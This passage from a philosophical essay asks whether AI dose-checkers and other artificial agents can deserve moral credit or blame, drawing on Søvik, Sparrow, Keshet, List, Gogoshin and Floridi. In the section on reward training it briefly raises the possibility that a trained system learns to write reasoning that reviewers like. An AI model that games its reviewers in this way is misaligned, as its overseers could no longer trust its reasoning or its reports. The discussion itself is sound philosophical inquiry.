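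Blame may also fail to cultivate anything good. Wallace describes a boss who yells at his staff and throws plates of food at the wall. His anger makes them more deferential but doesn't help them see what they ought to do. Even when anger is justified, people might behave well only to make it stop, which is the wrong kind of reason. Wallace answers that blame works best as the start of a process in which wrongdoers acknowledge what they did, apologise and make amends. The doctor might at first apologise only to calm the manager down. But to apologise properly to the patient, he has to think about what could have happened to the patient, which was the reason to check the order.

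### Fairness

Fischer explains how Wallace's standard of fairness accounts for excuses and exemptions. An excuse shows that someone did not intentionally violate a moral requirement, and it is unfair to blame people who have done nothing wrong. An exempt person lacks what Wallace calls "reflective self-control", the general ability to grasp moral reasons and to control one's actions in light of them. It would be unfair to hold people to requirements they can't understand or follow.

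All of this is compatible with determinism. Wallace thinks determinism would not remove the capacity for reflective self-control, even if it sometimes removed the opportunity to use it.

The doctor's case raises one difficulty for this account of excuses. He never intended to write ten times the right dose. If he decided to skip a check to save time, Wallace can say that decision was his wrong choice. But if the check never crossed his mind, it is hard to find a choice to blame him for, and many people would blame him anyway.

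Fischer raises a different problem. Suppose someone electronically implants a new value in a man's brain, along with a temporary reluctance to reflect on it, and he intentionally does something wrong as a result. He has no excuse in Wallace's sense, because he chose to do wrong. He isn't exempt either, because his general abilities are undamaged. But he doesn't seem responsible.

Wallace had argued in his book that an implanted motive does not by itself remove responsibility, any more than the influence of television does. But he thought the man is temporarily exempt if the implant disables his self-control. Fischer replies that the man's self-control is not impaired and that he merely doesn't use it. If Wallace answers that the implant cuts the man off from his abilities, Wallace will have to explain why determinism does not do the same to everyone who acts without thinking. Fischer would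 look at the history of the act and deny that the man had the right kind of control over it.

Perhaps Wallace could say that a reluctance to reflect is an impairment when hardly any reason could overcome it. That would exempt the man without exempting everyone else, because most people who act without thinking would stop if they noticed a good enough reason. But he would still be responsible if his reluctance were weaker, which Fischer would presumably not accept.

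Fairness also seems better suited to limiting blame than to explaining why we should blame or praise anyone. It may be fair to reprimand the doctor, but the manager still needs a reason to do it, such as protecting her patients. Praise raises questions of fairness mainly when it goes to the wrong person. If the hospital's newsletter congratulated the doctor on the ward's safety record and left out the nurse who caught his mistake, she could fairly complain.

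### Deserved praise and useful praise

Suppose the nurse withheld the dose out of concern for the patient on her last night before retiring. She is as conscientious as anyone could be, she dislikes fuss, and nobody else will hear the manager praise her. The praise will not change how anyone behaves, so Schlick would see no reason to give it. But if anyone can deserve credit in the basic sense, she does. Vargas could say that a good system gives credit for acts like hers, even though the credit will not improve her. Pereboom would deny that she deserves credit in the basic sense, but his view allows the patient to thank her, as the patient might want to do.

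Suppose that a newly qualified nurse withheld the dose only because she confused the patient with one who was going home. She is losing confidence and may leave the profession. If the manager praises her vigilance in front of the whole ward, she may stay, and her colleagues may check their patients' doses more carefully. The praise would be useful, and it might not be unfair to anyone if no other member of staff had caught the error, but she has done nothing to deserve it.

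Vargas would have reason to hesitate here, because the new nurse would learn that she can get credit for vigilance without being vigilant. The case would be different if she had withheld the dose for fear of a reprimand and the manager thanked her for looking after the patient. The thanks might lead her to think of her work as looking after patients, and so help to produce the concern that would have made the praise deserved. Children learn to be kind partly in this way, from adults who treat them as if they were kind already.

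The manager may not know which of these nurses she has. She could say just that withholding the dose was right, which is true in every case and may encourage the staff to be careful. But the retiring nurse, who acted out of concern for her patient, would then get only a favourable grade.

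## Whether an artificial agent can be morally responsible

The ward manager can say that the two AI checkers did the right thing, as she can of any nurse who withheld the dose. But to give a checker credit, she would have to think it was morally responsible for its flag. Søvik (2022), in *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, explains that philosophers disagree about what moral responsibility requires. "Standardists" think that a responsible agent needs certain internal states, such as rationality, free will or consciousness. "Functionalists" look only at what a system does, as Floridi and Sanders did when they defined good agents by a threshold. Standardists who deny that machines can be responsible usually argue that someone designed the machine, that it feels nothing, that nobody can punish it, or that it does not act for moral reasons.

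### Design and manipulation

A checker flags dangerous doses because its designers wanted it to. This might mean that the flag is not really the checker's own act:

1. An agent is morally responsible for an act only if the values and rules behind the act are its own.
2. Values and rules are not an agent's own if other people installed them.
3. Designers install the values and rules on which a machine acts.
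4. So a machine is not morally responsible for what it does.

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that even a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs would lack autonomy because of its history. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who thinks autonomy depends on how people acquired their values as well as on what they can do now. On his view, if someone put a whole new set of desires into a woman's brain, she would not be responsible for what she then did. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also compares design to covert manipulation, because a machine may choose what to do, but its designers fixed the beliefs and desires behind the choice.

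The best reply is that nobody chooses her first values. The nurse got hers from her parents and teachers, and she can still deserve credit. The woman with the new desires is different because those desires pushed aside values she already had, whereas a new machine has no earlier values to push aside.

In another of Mele's cases, a goddess in a deterministic universe designs a zygote, a fertilised egg, so that it will grow into someone who kills a particular person on a particular day. Nobody interferes with him or replaces his values after that. He grows up, thinks about what to do and commits the murder, yet he does not seem free.

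If the same zygote had formed by chance and everything afterwards had happened the same way, the resulting man would have had the same childhood, abilities and reasons as the designed man. It is hard to see how one could be responsible and the other not. Some philosophers conclude that determinism excuses them both, and others conclude that both are to blame, but on either view having a designer makes no difference.

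The goddess may still seem to matter because she planned that particular murder. But the checkers' designers wanted the checkers to catch dangerous orders in general, much as parents want a child to be honest, and did not plan the flag for this patient.

Søvik answers Mele differently and argues that agents gradually form themselves. They start with desires they did not choose, act on them, and remember what turned out well or badly, which influences what they choose next. The goddess could not guarantee the murder if some of these events were undetermined. In Søvik's view, a machine could likewise start out with no freedom and gain some by learning, so people should blame the designer at first and the machine later. His point about learning is plausible, but chance seems to add little to responsibility. If the goddess had tossed a coin to choose between two temperaments, the man would be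 no more responsible for the one he got.

Pereboom describes four cases in which a man called Professor Plum kills someone. In the first, scientists control his brain from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his family and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom sees no important difference between each case and the next, so he excuses Plum in all four.

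A checker with a fixed dose limit resembles Plum in the second case. One that has learned from examples and corrections is more like Plum in the third, but so is anyone who had a strict upbringing. If strictly raised adults are responsible and trained machines cannot be, something other than the training must explain the difference. Fischer and Ravizza could say that a person comes to see herself as someone others can fairly blame or thank. Today's checkers presumably don't see themselves this way, but that isn't because they have a designer.

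Patrick Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, tries to determine whether an agent can be morally responsible by tracing its rules back to their source. A mousetrap deserves no praise for catching a mouse, because people supplied the rule it follows. Hew extends this reasoning to systems whose rules come from other systems, which may in turn have got their rules from elsewhere. He argues that if every such chain reaches a human outside the original system after a finite number of steps, that system deserves neither praise nor blame, and the humans at the ends of the chains are responsible for it.

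A learning system changes its own rules, but Hew points out that it does so using a fixed program that a human wrote, so learning only lengthens the chain between the human and the rules. If a machine built another machine, and so on for a thousand generations until the last built a mousetrap, the mousetrap would deserve no more praise than any other mousetrap. To pass Hew's test, a system would have to rewrite the mechanism that supplies its rules, so that the chain led back to the system itself. Hew thought that no technology foreseeable at the time could do this, but did not claim that it was impossible.

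Adults pass because Hew counts them among the suppliers of their own rules. But an adult does not rewrite the basic way her brain learns either. She inherited it from her ancestors, and no engineer wrote it. Perhaps this matters because an engineer could take the credit instead, but credit is not a fixed amount. If the nurse's mother taught her to stand up for people, her mother may deserve some credit without the nurse deserving any less.

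### Feeling nothing

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, argues that machines cannot be moral agents because they are not sentient, meaning that they cannot feel. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A morally responsible agent must understand why it matters whether others are hurt or helped.
2. Only a being that can feel is able to understand this.
3. Machines cannot feel.
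4. So machines cannot be morally responsible.

Søvik accepts the third premise for the robots he discusses. He even thinks human consciousness is not physical. But he argues that physical processes in the brain cause people's choices, so a robot could have similar processes without any experience. It would need to compare possible acts with its goals, remember how earlier acts turned out, and change its behaviour when people praised or blamed it.

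Søvik supports this with examples of what people do without being aware of it. Drivers deep in conversation adjust to the traffic. People with blindsight, who have no conscious experience of seeing, can find their way through a maze. In an experiment by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues, as Søvik describes it, people had to work out a hidden system of clues to choose cards from two decks. Several minutes before they consciously solved the problem, they began to sweat when they were about to draw from the wrong deck. Søvik thinks people can respond to blame in this way too. A man whose wife has complained about the toilet seat may later put it down without thinking.

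These examples are less helpful than they seem, because everyone in them is conscious at other times. The driver learned to drive while paying attention and knows what it would mean to hit someone. The man with the toilet seat heard his wife complain. Søvik admits that a robot that was never conscious would differ from them, because it would not understand anything in the way people do, and praise and blame would not feel good or bad to it. He therefore distinguishes conscious from non-conscious responsibility and claims only the non-conscious kind for robots.

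The importance of non-conscious responsibility depends on the purpose of holding agents responsible. Søvik adopts Vargas's view that the purpose is to cultivate better conduct, and a robot that improves when people criticise it can serve this purpose without feeling anything. Someone who thinks that wrongdoers deserve to feel guilty will consider non-conscious responsibility less important.

Whether an agent that feels nothing can deserve credit depends mainly on whether it can care about a patient. If a nurse is so numb with grief that she feels nothing on her shift, but still checks a dose because the patient could die, she surely deserves credit. Véliz could answer that the nurse knows from her own life what suffering is, which seems right. The example therefore shows that credit does not require feeling at the time, but it leaves open whether an agent that had never felt anything could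 care. The sentience argument is harder to answer than the argument from design.

### Punishing a machine

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who writes about military robots, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* explains why Sparrow thinks that it makes no sense to hold the aircraft responsible. His argument is roughly this:

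1. A responsible agent is a proper target of praise or blame, and therefore of reward or punishment.
2. People can punish an agent only if it can suffer, and its suffering must matter enough that inflicting it on an innocent agent would be a serious wrong.
3. Machines cannot suffer in this way.
4. So machines are not responsible agents.

Sparrow allows that an advanced machine might have desires, which people could frustrate by confining or destroying it, but he does not think this would make it suffer in the relevant sense. If engineers built a machine that could suffer in that sense, there would be little point in sending it to war to spare human soldiers.

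The Gradient replies that people could do something very like punishing a robot without making it suffer. A robot that works among people needs to learn from their criticism, so engineers should give it "machine guilt", a state that represents that the robot did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and causes it to revise its assessment of similar acts. Unlike people, who have to feel guilty to improve, the robot could improve without pain. Disabling such a robot in a way that condemned its act could teach it or other robots to behave differently, and might help to restore people's trust. If these are good reasons to punish a person, they are also reasons to do the same to a robot.

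Retributivists, who think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, will say that this leaves out the point of punishment. The Gradient suggests that some people who want wrongdoers to suffer simply enjoy it, but a person can think that a war criminal deserves to suffer without looking forward to it. The essay also raises the problem, for its own proposal, that engineers could build the robot to revise its assessments as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. It would then not need punishing, and telling it would look rather like repairing it.

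Sparrow's first premise is also doubtful. If the doctor died before anyone noticed his order, nobody could punish him, but he would still be to blame. Scanlon and Pereboom both describe ways to blame people that do not involve making them suffer. Praise does not require rewards either, since the nurse deserves credit even if nobody rewards her. A machine could therefore be responsible even if nobody could punish it.

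People seem willing to blame robots. The Gradient describes an experiment in which participants looked for hidden items while a humanoid robot called Robovie kept score. Every participant found more than the seven items required, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Afterwards, 65% thought that Robovie was at least somewhat accountable, whereas nobody said this of a vending machine. Most participants also believed that Robovie was acting on its own, but the experimenters were controlling it from out of sight, which means that many participants blamed the robot for something the experimenters had done.

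### Acting for moral reasons

A shopkeeper who is honest only for profit deserves no moral credit, and a similar objection applies to machines:

1. An agent deserves moral credit only if it acts for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, an agent must recognise it as a reason, and not just follow rules that lead to the same act.
3. Machines just follow rules.
4. So machines do not deserve moral credit.

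According to The Gradient, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) think that robots can only follow pre-programmed rules and cannot appreciate reasons. They conclude that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons that make moral decisions.

The Gradient replies that this picture of AI is out of date. A program that learns to play chess well becomes sensitive to things like the safety of its king, even if nobody wrote a rule about them. Engineers could similarly train a program on recordings of road accidents and near misses, with human ratings of how morally good or bad each possible response would be. People also often respond to moral features without consulting a rule, as when they recoil at seeing someone hurt a puppy.

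This makes the third premise look false, but the second is still a problem. The chess program responds to its king's safety because doing so helps it win. The driving program might swerve to avoid a child because swerving earned high ratings in training. It would then be more like the shopkeeper than someone who wants to save the child.

Joseph Keshet gives a version of the objection that does not assume hand-written rules. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, discusses language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text one small piece at a time. At each step, the model calculates how probable each possible next piece is, and then usually picks one at random in line with those probabilities. Keshet argues that this process cannot make a model responsible:

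1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs thoughts that have meaning for the agent itself, and must be able to regard its acts as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have no such thoughts and do not regard their outputs as their own.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

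Keshet illustrates the second premise with a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading is faulty, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken. Keshet thinks a language model's words are like the thermometer's reading, because the model has learned how words relate to each other but not what they stand for. Some models also process images or sound, but Keshet argues that they still rely mainly on patterns in text.

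Keshet denies that a model is choosing when it gives different answers to the same question, because randomness does not make an answer the model's own. This seems right, and is also a good reply to Søvik's claim that chance can help make a machine free.

The fourth premise is harder to defend. Someone could describe the nurse's decision using only the electrical signals in her brain, without mentioning the patient. Even if that description included every physical detail, she would still have had a reason to withhold the dose. Likewise, the fact that a model calculates probabilities does not show that it never responds to reasons. Keshet would have to show that nothing in the calculation plays the part that recognising a reason plays in a person.

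Functionalists about the mind make a similar point. They think a state is a belief or a desire because of what it does within the whole system, whatever the system is made of. Keshet replies that producing the same outputs from the same inputs does not prove that a system's states mean anything to it. But most functionalists think that what happens between input and output also matters, so this reply does not settle the question.

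Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. Keshet describes how models learn to predict the next piece of human-written text, and says that sampling plays no part in this. Developers usually then train the models further by having them generate answers and rewarding the better ones, so at that stage the models do learn from their own output.

Keshet argues more convincingly that a model may not be committed to what it says. It may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another defend breaking them, without treating either claim as binding. People contradict themselves too, but if a friend points this out, they normally feel some pressure to give up one claim or explain the difference. A model can also give an explanation when asked, but the explanation may not express any lasting view.

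### Fitting answers

One way to test whether a model responds to moral reasons is to change the details of a case and see whether its judgement changes. For example, a model that checks medication orders and understands why an overdose is dangerous should accept a large dose for a patient who has built up a tolerance. Its judgement should not depend on whether the doctor worded the order politely.

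Many tests of language models do not make such comparisons. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, describes work in which researchers gave GPT-4 a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure moral development, and reported a score in the range of graduate students. Dai objects that such studies treat moral decision-making as a mapping from inputs to outputs. A model could also score highly because its training data included many discussions of similar dilemmas.

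Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with people. They first gave 22 dilemmas to the models and to 285 people in the United States. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, and more inclined to favour doing nothing when breaking a moral rule would produce a better result. A second study, with 474 people, varied the wording of the questions. Most of the models, unlike the people, leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the same choice was worded differently. The biases towards doing nothing and towards answering "no" appeared again in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from the online forum Reddit.

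Whether a question invites a "yes" or a "no" is not a moral reason, so a model that changes its advice because of it is not responding only to the merits of the case. The researchers traced the biases mainly to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. This suggests that predicting text does not inevitably produce them, and that Keshet's explanation may be incomplete.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could pick out the morally important facts for themselves. They compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On the short, tidy stories that such tests normally use, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. On new stories in which the researchers hid the important facts among irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than the ordinary people.

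A nurse has to find the important facts in this way, because a patient's chart does not label them. A model that reasons well only when someone else has picked out those facts lacks part of what acting for moral reasons involves. But these results do not support the claim that language models in general only imitate moral reasoning, since some of the models handled the harder stories and developers have since released much more capable ones. Better scores would not solve the shopkeeper's problem, because a model could find every important fact and use it only to produce an answer that people would rate highly.

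Keshet also cites Barabadi and colleagues' 2026 comparison of human and AI moral reasoning as evidence that people often see models as only superficially like agents. But the participants who blamed Robovie were wrong about who was controlling it, so people's impressions of a system are weak evidence either way.

### Companies and machines

Christian List and Philip Pettit give a positive account of what responsibility requires in their book *Group Agency* (2011), which is mainly about organised groups such as companies. As Dai quotes them, an agent is fit to be held responsible if and only if it meets three conditions:

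1. It faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to make moral judgements about its options.
3. It has the control it needs to choose between them.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List thinks well-organised companies can meet conditions like these. A company may have an ethics committee that judges whether a plan is permissible, and procedures that stop the plan if it is not. Outsiders can challenge what the company has done and get reasons in reply, which is not possible with a storm or a dog. List regards such a company as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. If a company can be responsible, he sees no reason in principle why a computer system could not be, but he does not think existing AI systems meet the conditions.

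List also warns against concluding that a machine must be responsible because nobody else is to blame. No human is responsible for the enormous damage a hurricane can do, but that does not make the hurricane responsible.

One weakness of the comparison is that the people on a company's ethics committee can already make moral judgements, whereas a computer system has no such members. Courtenage argues that this difference lets companies escape the influence of their design, while most machines cannot, even though people design both. List answers that the whole system must be able to give and respond to reasons, but how it does so does not matter. No single cell in the nurse's brain can make a moral judgement, yet she can, which supports his answer. An agent can therefore be responsible even if none of its parts is. But this does not show that any machine has the required abilities, which List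 regards as an empirical question.

On the ward, the choice between flagging the order and letting it through is morally significant, so the first condition is fairly easy to meet. A checker that only compares doses with a fixed limit fails the second condition, because it makes no moral judgement. A checker that runs on a language model might meet it, depending on how much weight one gives the evidence above.

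Dai has most doubts about control. A system might represent a sound moral judgement and still be unable to act on it. A checker that can only display a warning controls whether the warning appears but not whether the patient gets the drug, so at most it could be responsible for the warning. That would be enough for some credit, since a junior nurse who could only raise the alarm would deserve credit for raising it.

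### Reliable behaviour

Dane Leigh Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, sets a much lower standard. She agrees with Strawson that we should look for the conditions of responsibility in how people actually treat one another, but she thinks that praise and blame mainly regulate behaviour. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house, but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment stings, which gives him a reason to keep future promises. But breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out. So the resentment trains him to behave well without necessarily making him more responsive to why breaking the promise was wrong.

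Gogoshin adds that people cannot see one another's motives, rarely ask why someone did the right thing, and often praise people who were only trying to impress. She concludes that our practices require only the capacity to behave reliably in line with moral norms, and that a robot with this capacity would be a morally responsible agent. People need to be sensitive to approval and disapproval to acquire the capacity, but a robot does not, because its designers can build the capacity in.

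People care about motives and look for evidence of them, even though they cannot observe motives directly. Excuses and gratitude are hard to make sense of if only behaviour matters. The manager would accept a good excuse from the doctor, and the daughter would not thank a nurse who had held back the dose to sell it.

Gogoshin accepts that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to follow them reliably. Her standard therefore also has the strange consequence that these adults are not responsible agents. A man who had been cruel all his life would escape responsibility because he had never behaved better.

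Gogoshin argues that a robot's programming need not rule out responsibility, citing Wolf's view that someone who could not act badly can still deserve praise. But Wolf credits such a person for acting for the right reasons, which Gogoshin does not require of robots. A robot that met only Gogoshin's standard would earn a favourable grade for its behaviour, but not the credit that Wolf describes. Gogoshin would partly agree, since she says that such a robot would lack the moral autonomy of someone who acts for moral reasons, and that it might never be appropriate to blame it.

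### Whether reward is a form of praise

Developers often train AI systems by scoring their answers. The training program then adjusts the system so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones become less likely. Søvik sees a parallel with praise and blame. He mentions robots that learn from a person saying "positive" or "negative", and others that adjust their behaviour to people's facial expressions. He suggests that a robot could treat praise as good and blame as bad, and weigh them when deciding what to do.

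Schlick would probably have accepted the parallel between praise and a training score, since he thought that responsibility was a matter of where to apply a motive. But a score, unlike ordinary praise, does not credit the recipient with anything. When the manager praises the nurse, the nurse can ask what she did well or say that the credit belongs to someone else. The system does not have to understand its score, or even represent it, because the training program changes the system directly. Another program may have calculated the score without any person looking at the answer.

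Gogoshin might reply that praise for a small child often works much like training by reward, by making her more likely to share. But praise that only encourages a child helps her become someone who can deserve credit, and does not show that she already deserves it. Training by reward could at most help a machine become an agent that can deserve credit.

Training may also produce the wrong motive. A score based only on the answer rewards whatever process led to it. A system that flagged the overdose because it was dangerous would get the same score as one that flagged it because reviewers like cautious answers. Developers can score the written reasoning as well, but a system could learn to write reasoning that reviewers like.

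Comments in ordinary language come closer to praise. A pharmacist might write to a checker built on a language model, "You were right to flag this, because his kidneys could not have coped". The checker could use this in the rest of the conversation, and could even reply that the other checker had flagged the problem first. But unless someone stores the comment or uses it in later training, it will not affect how the checker handles the next patient, so it may change the checker less than feedback that is less like praise.

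### Choosing not to build such agents

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, thinks we should choose not to build artificial moral agents. She holds that humans are responsible for what their artefacts do. Engineers have more control over what they put into a machine than parents have over whether their child becomes a responsible adult. So even if a responsible machine is possible, people still have to ask whether they have any good reason to make one.

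Gogoshin takes Bryson's argument against building such machines as indirect evidence that they are possible, since there would be little point in opposing something nobody could build. This is weak evidence, because someone can argue against a project as a precaution without knowing whether it would succeed.

Like Bryson, List worries that people will use machines to escape responsibility, but he would not rule out machines that are responsible for what they do. He would allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or legal representatives take full responsibility for them. The first option would give developers a reason to build the agents that Bryson wants them to avoid. She could accept the second, which keeps a human answerable. The Gradient adds that it would be wrong to send a robot to fight among innocent people in a war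 if it could not recognise their innocence as a reason not to attack.

A hospital may be able to satisfy all of them for now by buying a checker that takes account of a patient's tolerance, kidney function and pain, while the manufacturer and the pharmacists remain responsible for what the checker does. This works only if a checker can be sensitive to morally relevant facts without being a responsible agent. If it can't, following Bryson's advice would mean doing without the better checker, which might harm some patients.

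## Responsibility when people and artificial agents act as a team

The nurse acted on warnings from two programs, and the warnings would have achieved nothing if she had ignored them. We might naturally say that the nurse and the programs kept the patient safe as a team. People use "team" for several kinds of joint activity, and the credit a member can earn depends partly on the kind.

### Three ways of acting together

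Sometimes people's acts add up to a result none of them intended. If hundreds of people take the same short cut across a lawn, they wear a path into it, though most of them have never met.

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, describes something closer, which he calls a shared intention. You and I share an intention to paint a house if each of us intends that we paint it together. Each of us must also intend that we do so because we both want to, and through plans that fit together. All of this must be out in the open between us. Our plans don't fit together if I want the whole house red, you want it blue and neither of us will give way. But we can have different reasons for painting it. You might want a new colour, while I want to cover the mildew.

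A group agent is an organised group, such as a company, that has aims and makes decisions as a unit. It can keep its aims while its members change, and its procedures can produce a decision that no member would have made alone. People can also act together without forming a group agent, as when two friends paint a house.

On the ward, the doctor and the nurse share an intention to treat the patient safely. The doctor wrote a dangerous order, but he would presumably want a nurse to stop it, so withholding the dose carried out their shared plan. A nurse who withheld it only because she feared a reprimand could share the same intention, since Bratman allows people to take part for different reasons. So sharing the intention is not enough to earn a nurse moral credit.

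A checker that compares each order with a fixed limit does not share this intention. It would display the same warning even if no nurse were on duty. A more capable checker might detect that the doctor had dismissed the first warning and send the next one to a pharmacist. It would then be adjusting its activity to other people's plans, which is much of what Bratman looks for, but it could intend something only if programs can have intentions at all.

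The hospital is probably a group agent, and it decided that two programs should check every order. It may deserve credit for that decision even if the nurse acted only out of fear. If it bought the second checker just to lower its insurance premiums, it acted out of self-interest, like Kant's shopkeeper, but that doesn't reduce the credit due to a nurse who acted for the patient's sake.

### Many hands

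When many people contribute to a result, it can be hard to tell who was responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The operator who had learned to ignore error messages was only one of the people involved in the Therac-25 overdoses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about the machine's reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports as contributing factors. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame a single person, and one person's negligence alone might not have killed anybody.

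Somebody may still have been responsible, since many of those involved could have acted differently. The difficulty is partly in finding out who knew what. Some of them were also far from the harm, such as a programmer who may never meet the patients her code affects, and whose code may affect them years after she wrote it.

Many people can also contribute to a good result. Someone set the dose limit, someone persuaded the hospital to pay for a second checker, and someone may have removed the false alarms that would have led the nurses to ignore both. The patient's daughter thanks the nurse, who may well deserve it, but she leaves out the others partly because she has never met them.

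Adding members to a team does not always make it safer. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. The crews of two other warships nearby had correctly identified the plane as civilian but did not dispute the mistake. According to the Encyclopedia, their captains thought the *Vincennes*, which had a sophisticated automated defence system called Aegis, had information they lacked. Similarly, a nurse who was uneasy about a dose might give it because neither checker had objected.

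### When harmless acts combine

People made mistakes in these cases, but Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, considers cases in which nobody may have made one. Acts that are neither good nor bad in themselves can combine to produce something good or bad, and he calls the combination a distributed moral action. The agents might be people, programs, or groups of people working through software. Suppose two doctors, neither of whom can see the other's order, prescribe drugs that are safe alone but dangerous together.

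Floridi thinks that ethics usually overlooks such cases because it concentrates on what individuals intend. Alice and Bob may each intend something different, and their acts may together cause a third thing that neither intended. If people were responsible only for what they intend, neither would be responsible for that result, but this principle is too strict, since people also blame one another for carelessness. The two doctors might be to blame if a phone call would have revealed the danger. But there may be cases where no reasonable amount of care would have been enough.

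Floridi starts from whoever or whatever the action affects, and asks whether they are better or worse off. He then proposes roughly the following procedure:

1. Identify the combined action that had the good or bad result.
2. Identify all the agents that helped to cause it.
3. Treat each of them as fully responsible by default.
4. Use rules, incentives and other kinds of pressure to improve the result.
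5. Repeat the process until the result is satisfactory.

The third step is modelled on back propagation, a method of training neural networks in which a program works backwards from a wrong answer and adjusts the connections that produced it. The step also resembles strict liability, under which someone who sells adulterated milk is guilty even if they were careful. Agents can escape responsibility by showing that they were not involved, and Floridi allows that some may deserve less of it than others. The third step would also include some programs, because its conditions are much the same as those in Floridi and Sanders's definition of an agent.

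Ideally, the procedure would never be needed. If all the agents know in advance that each of them will be fully responsible, and that the others know this too, they have a reason to be careful and to restrain one another. The two doctors, for example, might phone each other before prescribing anything.

Floridi supports the proposal with two Dutch court cases. Dutch law allows two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled that when three did so, all of them were fully responsible, not just the third, because any of them could easily have put things right. Another rule allowed up to three boats to moor side by side on a certain river. When a fourth joined them, the court held only the fourth responsible, because it would have been much harder for the other three to do anything about it.

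These rulings show that several people can each be fully responsible for one result, but not that people can be responsible without any fault. In both cases the court asked who could easily have corrected the situation, which is close to the ordinary question of who had a fair chance to avoid doing wrong. A cyclist who notices a third rider beside him and does nothing is at fault, though only slightly.

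### What faultless responsibility leaves out

Floridi accepts that it may seem unfair to hold people responsible for something they neither intended nor could have prevented. He replies that some cases are tragic, and the unfairness is part of the tragedy. He also argues that people who know the rules in advance have less reason to complain, and that the purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent harm and encourage good results, not to blame or punish anyone.

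When people ask whether a doctor was responsible for harming a patient, they often want to know whether he cared enough about the patient to take precautions. Floridi's procedure is not designed to answer that, though it may be a sensible way to run a hospital. If the two doctors could not have discovered that their drugs were dangerous in combination, the daughter would be mistaken to resent them, even if her resentment led the hospital to connect its records. Floridi says that agents who are responsible in his sense can be blamed or praised, but the responsibility he allocates seems closer to liability than to blame.

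The same difficulty affects praise. Floridi suggests that people are more likely to pursue good results if more of them share in the praise and rewards. By default, then, everyone who helped to keep the patient safe would get full credit, including a nurse who withheld the dose because she had confused him with someone else. The incentive might justify paying the whole ward a safety bonus, but it would not show that the nurse deserved moral credit, because praise can be useful without being deserved.

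Floridi also worries that his procedure might make people too cautious. Some cyclists might never ride in pairs, in case a third joined them, and some agents might leave the network. A ward that held every nurse fully responsible for every bad result would probably have trouble filling its shifts. Floridi suggests incentives for taking reasonable risks, and notes that people remain individually responsible for recklessness. This second point makes the proposal easier to accept, because faultless responsibility then supplements ordinary responsibility without replacing it.

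### Subordinates and hybrids

Floridi's default treats all the agents in a network alike, whereas most teams have someone in charge. Sven Nyholm, a philosopher who writes about the ethics of robots, thinks that robots such as self-driving cars act as subordinates in collaborations that humans lead. People set the robot's goals, supervise it and can stop it, so they are the ones to hold responsible if it does harm.

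Nyholm's view fits the ward fairly well, since the hospital chose what the checkers should look for and the nurse decided what to do about their warnings. But being a subordinate does not usually remove responsibility. A junior nurse who knowingly gives a fatal dose because a consultant told her to is also to blame, and one who refuses deserves credit. If a checker deserves neither blame nor credit, that must be because it lacks some ability that the junior nurse has. Nyholm's view therefore explains why the people in charge are responsible better than it explains why the robot is not.

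It can also be unclear who is leading. A ward might require a nurse to approve every dose but give her so little time that she approves whatever the checkers let through. She would officially be the leader, but the programs would make most of the decisions. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for all of them, and the managers who arranged her work might be more responsible than she is.

Some philosophers give machines a larger role. Neuhäuser, for example, suggests that people and machines can together form a morally responsible hybrid agent, and that the machine carries some of the responsibility for what the hybrid does. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues that such hybrids cannot be morally responsible, and adds that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either.

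The second claim is persuasive because partial responsibility is still responsibility, and seems to require the same kind of agent as full responsibility. A machine can influence what people do without being that kind of agent. A slow lock on a drug cabinet may lead a nurse to reconsider a dose, but it does not take over any of her responsibility.

However, if a hospital is a responsible group agent, it does not stop being one when it installs a computer. If it replaced the committee that reviews dangerous prescriptions with a program, List would presumably ask whether the hospital as a whole could still recognise and respond to moral reasons. Hakli and Mäkelä, who think that engineering deprives robots of the autonomy that responsibility requires, might worry that the hospital's judgements now came from the program's designers. That worry would grow if programs replaced more of the hospital's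 staff, but it seems weak while people can still question and overrule the program's decisions. The hospital would then be responsible for what it did with the program, and the program would not have to be responsible as well.

### Whether a robot can be a good colleague

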